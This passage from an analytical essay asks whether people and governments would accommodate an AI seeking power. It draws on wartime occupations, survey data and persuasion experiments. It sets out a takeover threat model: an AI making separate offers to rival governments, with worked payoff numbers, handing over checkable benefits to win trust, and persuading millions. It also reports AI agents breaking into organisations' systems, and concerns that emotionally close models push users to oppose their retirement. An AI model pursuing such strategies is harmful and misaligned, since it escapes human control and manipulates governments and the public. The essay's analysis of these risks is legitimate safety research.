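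If lawful leaders stayed in office and told people to comply, many probably would. But people might suspect that the AI was threatening a president or had faked his broadcast, whereas Danes in 1940 had no reason to doubt that their king was really speaking. Such doubts could weaken compliance, but they could equally make it impossible to follow any leader who called for resistance. A government would also have nowhere obvious to go into exile. In the wartime cases, the effect of familiar authority can't be separated from that of good terms, so this prediction is only tentative.

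### Separate offers to rival governments

An AI might need to persuade only some countries. Shulman thinks it could approach countries that lagged behind in AI, or isolated ones such as North Korea, and offer them the technology to catch up in return for workers and sites to build on. They might accept because they feared their rivals more than the AI.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how such offers could work. Two rival governments of equal strength each control enough electricity and factory space to supply an AI, which needs only one of them. The AI separately offers to protect each country and put it ahead of its rival in return for supplies. A value of 100 represents what a government would have if the AI disappeared. If both refuse, they have a 60 per cent chance of defeating the AI and lose everything otherwise, which gives each an expected value of 60. If either accepts,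 nobody can stop the AI.

| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Government refuses | 60 | 10 |
| Government accepts | 80 if the AI keeps its promise, 0 if it doesn't | 15 |

When both accept, each gets only 15, just above the 10 it would get if it alone refused. This reflects a result in Mohseni's model, in which groups that can supply the same thing undercut one another until none gets more than it would have without a deal.

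Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI will keep its promise. Accepting alone is then worth 40 and joint refusal is worth 60, so the government should refuse if it trusts its rival to refuse too. If it expects the rival to accept, it should also accept, because that is worth 15 and refusing alone is worth 10. It does better to refuse if it thinks the chance that the rival will refuse is above 20 per cent. If its trust in the AI rises to 70 per cent, that threshold rises to about 56 per cent. Above 75 per cent trust, it does better to accept, whatever the rival does. If both governments reason this way, they each end up with 15 when they could have had 60.

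The AI could lower these thresholds. Shulman suggests it might hand over something with an immediate, checkable benefit. If that benefit were worth 20 even if the AI broke its promise, a government would need only 67 per cent trust in the AI before it accepted in every case. A weaker country might also value joint refusal less, because its stronger rival would still dominate it afterwards. If joint refusal were worth only 40 to that country, 50 per cent trust would be enough.

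In the example, each government's refusal depends on what it believes about the other, so a reliable way for rivals to check on one another would help. Their rivalry might also do damage before any AI made an offer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states could start a pre-emptive war before one of them developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A state that expected to fall behind could not rely on the winner's promises, much as people could not rely on a rising AI's.

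In August 1939 Stalin accepted separate terms from Germany and got eastern Poland, but 22 months later Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union and the United States became Britain's allies only after Germany had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. An AI that dealt with countries one at a time might similarly delay such an alliance until it was too late to matter. Of the six conditions, rivalry between states gives the clearest reason to expect some government to accommodate an AI, because only one government has to prefer the AI's offer to its neighbour's victory.

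## How people have responded to powerful AI so far

No AI has ruled a country or defeated an army, so nobody has had to choose between resisting one and accepting its terms. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Pollsters asked people how much power AI should have, researchers measured how well chatbots persuade, and users campaigned to bring back a chatbot its maker had withdrawn. In the summer of 2026, AI agents also caused harm that made the news, and the public, politicians and companies had to respond.

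### Whether people want AI to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project regularly surveys people around the world about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* announced that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But according to Project Liberty (2025), a newsletter, 58 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. So at least 30 per cent trusted a chatbot and did not trust officials, but the two results don't show that 58 per cent trusted the chatbot more.

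In one round of a Collective Intelligence Project survey, nearly 38 per cent of 1,052 participants in 68 countries thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. In the ninth round, 36.6 per cent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed, but the Collective Intelligence Project also asked how they would most like communities to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Even when assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and all came through an online survey site, so they do not represent any country's population.

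Other surveys show the same pattern. In January 2019 a Spanish university polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter said they would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions (Bischof 2019). Questions like this partly measure how much people dislike politicians. Very few people agree when a question asks them to give up the decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on parole, loans or hiring without human supervision.

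These answers are only weak evidence against accommodation, because they concern what people want. Danes voted overwhelmingly for democratic parties in 1943 and still obeyed an occupier they did not want. The questions also describe AI replacing a government, whereas Germany usually ruled western Europe through governments or officials that people already obeyed. Albania came closer to the German arrangement in September 2025, when its government appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister.

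People's beliefs about what AI systems are might also affect how they would respond to one that made demands. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, one in three people think their AI might be conscious. Someone who believes this may feel more sympathy for an AI's claims, but supporting legal rights for it would be a much bigger step.

### How well AI persuades

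*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a partner for about 14 minutes. The partner was an AI or a human persuader, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

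| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later trained against the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points. It lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Normally it answered within a second, wrote messages more than five times as long as theirs and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants largely failed to notice which were false.

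In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

In a follow-up in September 2026, usually ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

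Participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers and could lose at most £1. Renting a building to an AI or informing on a neighbour would be a much bigger step. An AI's influence is also limited by how many people turn to it for political advice. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which only 10 per cent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Pétain's influence also rested on a reputation he had built over decades, which an unfamiliar AI would lack.

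Fading matters less if an AI needs only one act from a person, or can talk to the same person every week. An AI with this skill could argue for its terms with millions of people at once, which would help it find people willing to cooperate. But a government could use similar systems to argue for resistance, so the experiments don't indicate whether AI persuasion would lead more people to cooperate or to resist.

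### Users who defended a chatbot

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. Thousands protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

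OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite the protests, this time with two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, including complaints about how the model's behaviour had changed while it was still available and about how well its successors replaced it.

Neither study can show how many users shared these feelings. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write posts for an audience. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts by theme, so the results depend partly on how it classified them. Some of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights, as customers do when a company takes away something they have paid for.

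Some researchers see users' attachment to AI models as a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a warning that a model built for emotional closeness can influence its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators may have to act before many people become attached to a model, because users will resist changes afterwards.

In an earlier case that Lai describes, some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to rebuild their companion's personality on another service when the app shut down. This comes closest to people acting on a chatbot's behalf, but they risked little, and people who post a hashtag risk even less. The Soulmate users acted out of affection, as a collaborationist acts out of sympathy, but they were trying to keep something they valued and were not serving an occupier. The campaigns suggest that a small minority would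 sympathise with a particular AI, and at first it might need no more helpers than that.

### Public opinion after the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from major technology firms broke into the systems of private companies, research institutions and government agencies, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). If these incidents had set off a rally, opinion should have hardened noticeably afterwards. The American polls in the table come from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the AP-NORC survey.

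| Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| January 2026 | Voters (Fox News) | Pace of AI | 59% too fast, 33% right, 6% too slow |
| May 2026 | Americans (Economist/YouGov) | Pace of AI | 71% too fast, 27% right, 2% too slow |
| September 2026 | 1,277 adults (Reuters/Ipsos) | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
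| September 2026 | 2,140 adults (AP-NORC) | Pace of AI | 64% too fast, 27% right, 8% too slow |

Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down well before any AI agent broke into anything, and the polls show no jump afterwards. But the pollsters used different wording and samples, so a modest change might not be visible in the table.

Reuters/Ipsos polls taken before and after some of the news found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. The September poll included about 1,300 people, so sampling alone could produce a change that small. Americans had also been turning against AI for other reasons. Gallup (2026), published at the end of July, found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 to 39 per cent in a year.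 Concern about jobs was a large part of this, since nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Semafor.

Most people who want a slowdown don't want a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September poll of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 per cent said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. So Americans care a lot about competing with China when they consider it alone, but less when they have to weigh it against safety. Neither group of pollsters asked what people would want if China were about to accept an AI's offer.

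Americans came closest to agreement on control. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control of AI real") reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults from early November, in which 59 per cent said fears that AI could escape human control were justified and 31 per cent said they were exaggerated. The oldest Russians were the most worried, while Americans under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to say that AI was moving too fast.

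But a rally also needs leaders to unite behind, and Americans had none on this issue. Only 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. In the same survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. Unlike the British in 1940, Americans mostly blamed companies based in their own country and wanted their government to restrain them. The response to the break-ins was closer to anger over an industrial accident than to a rally, though the agreement on human control might help a government organise one later.

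### Politicians, companies and their staff

Politicians who agreed on little else called for federal action, including Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump. Trump opposed slowing AI development because he thought it would help China. Members of both parties proposed bills, but Pointer reports that none was likely to advance soon, since Congress was in recess before the November elections. On 29 September major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that called for internal and external reviews of their work.

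OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed the public share sale it had planned for that year. This shows that a company can hold back a product at its own expense, at least for a time. But its rivals could still release theirs. Two governments would face the same difficulty if an AI made them separate offers, since one could accept even if the other refused.

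The people who build AI systems have more power than the public to slow AI development, because companies cannot easily replace them. In September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Straits Times. Employees had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July. Wu notes that signatories had to prove where they worked, for example with a company email address. The letter appeared in the same month as news of the largest break-in, so the incidents may have had little influence on it.

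Like AI researchers, the Norwegian teachers were hard to replace, but the teachers refused together. When a single researcher resigns, the company can fill the vacancy. A signed letter is a step towards organisation, but it doesn't hurt the company until the signatories stop work.

The warnings continued after the elections. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. By early December the incoming Congress had signalled it was willing to legislate, according to The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*.

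### Disapproval and daily use

People kept using AI even as their opinion of it worsened. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found both trends in March, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October that half of Britons used it every week. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42 per cent deliberately restricted their use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Using a product one distrusts is very different from obeying an occupier, but it again shows that people's disapproval is a poor guide to what they will give up.

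People may also view AI more favourably when they find it useful. In a British survey in October, 59 per cent viewed AI companies unfavourably, but among daily users 41 per cent viewed them favourably and 34 per cent unfavourably, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. This may be because people who like AI use it more. But if regular use makes people like it, an AI that provided medicines and income would start with some goodwill, and generous terms would work better than the surveys about control suggest.

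Some people already talk as if nobody could stop AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving lorries to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A member of the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk about public issues, argues in The Contrarian that this is one of the most common ways of thinking about AI. People imagine either a utopia or an apocalypse, and both seem inevitable, so regulation seems pointless. The institute wants its readers to describe AI as a product that companies make and governments can regulate, so it has a reason to stress the harm of fatalism.

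Of all this evidence, the fatalism points most directly towards accommodation, since it resembles the belief in a German victory in 1940. It is still weak evidence, because people who feel helpless about AI's progress have not yet been told to obey it.
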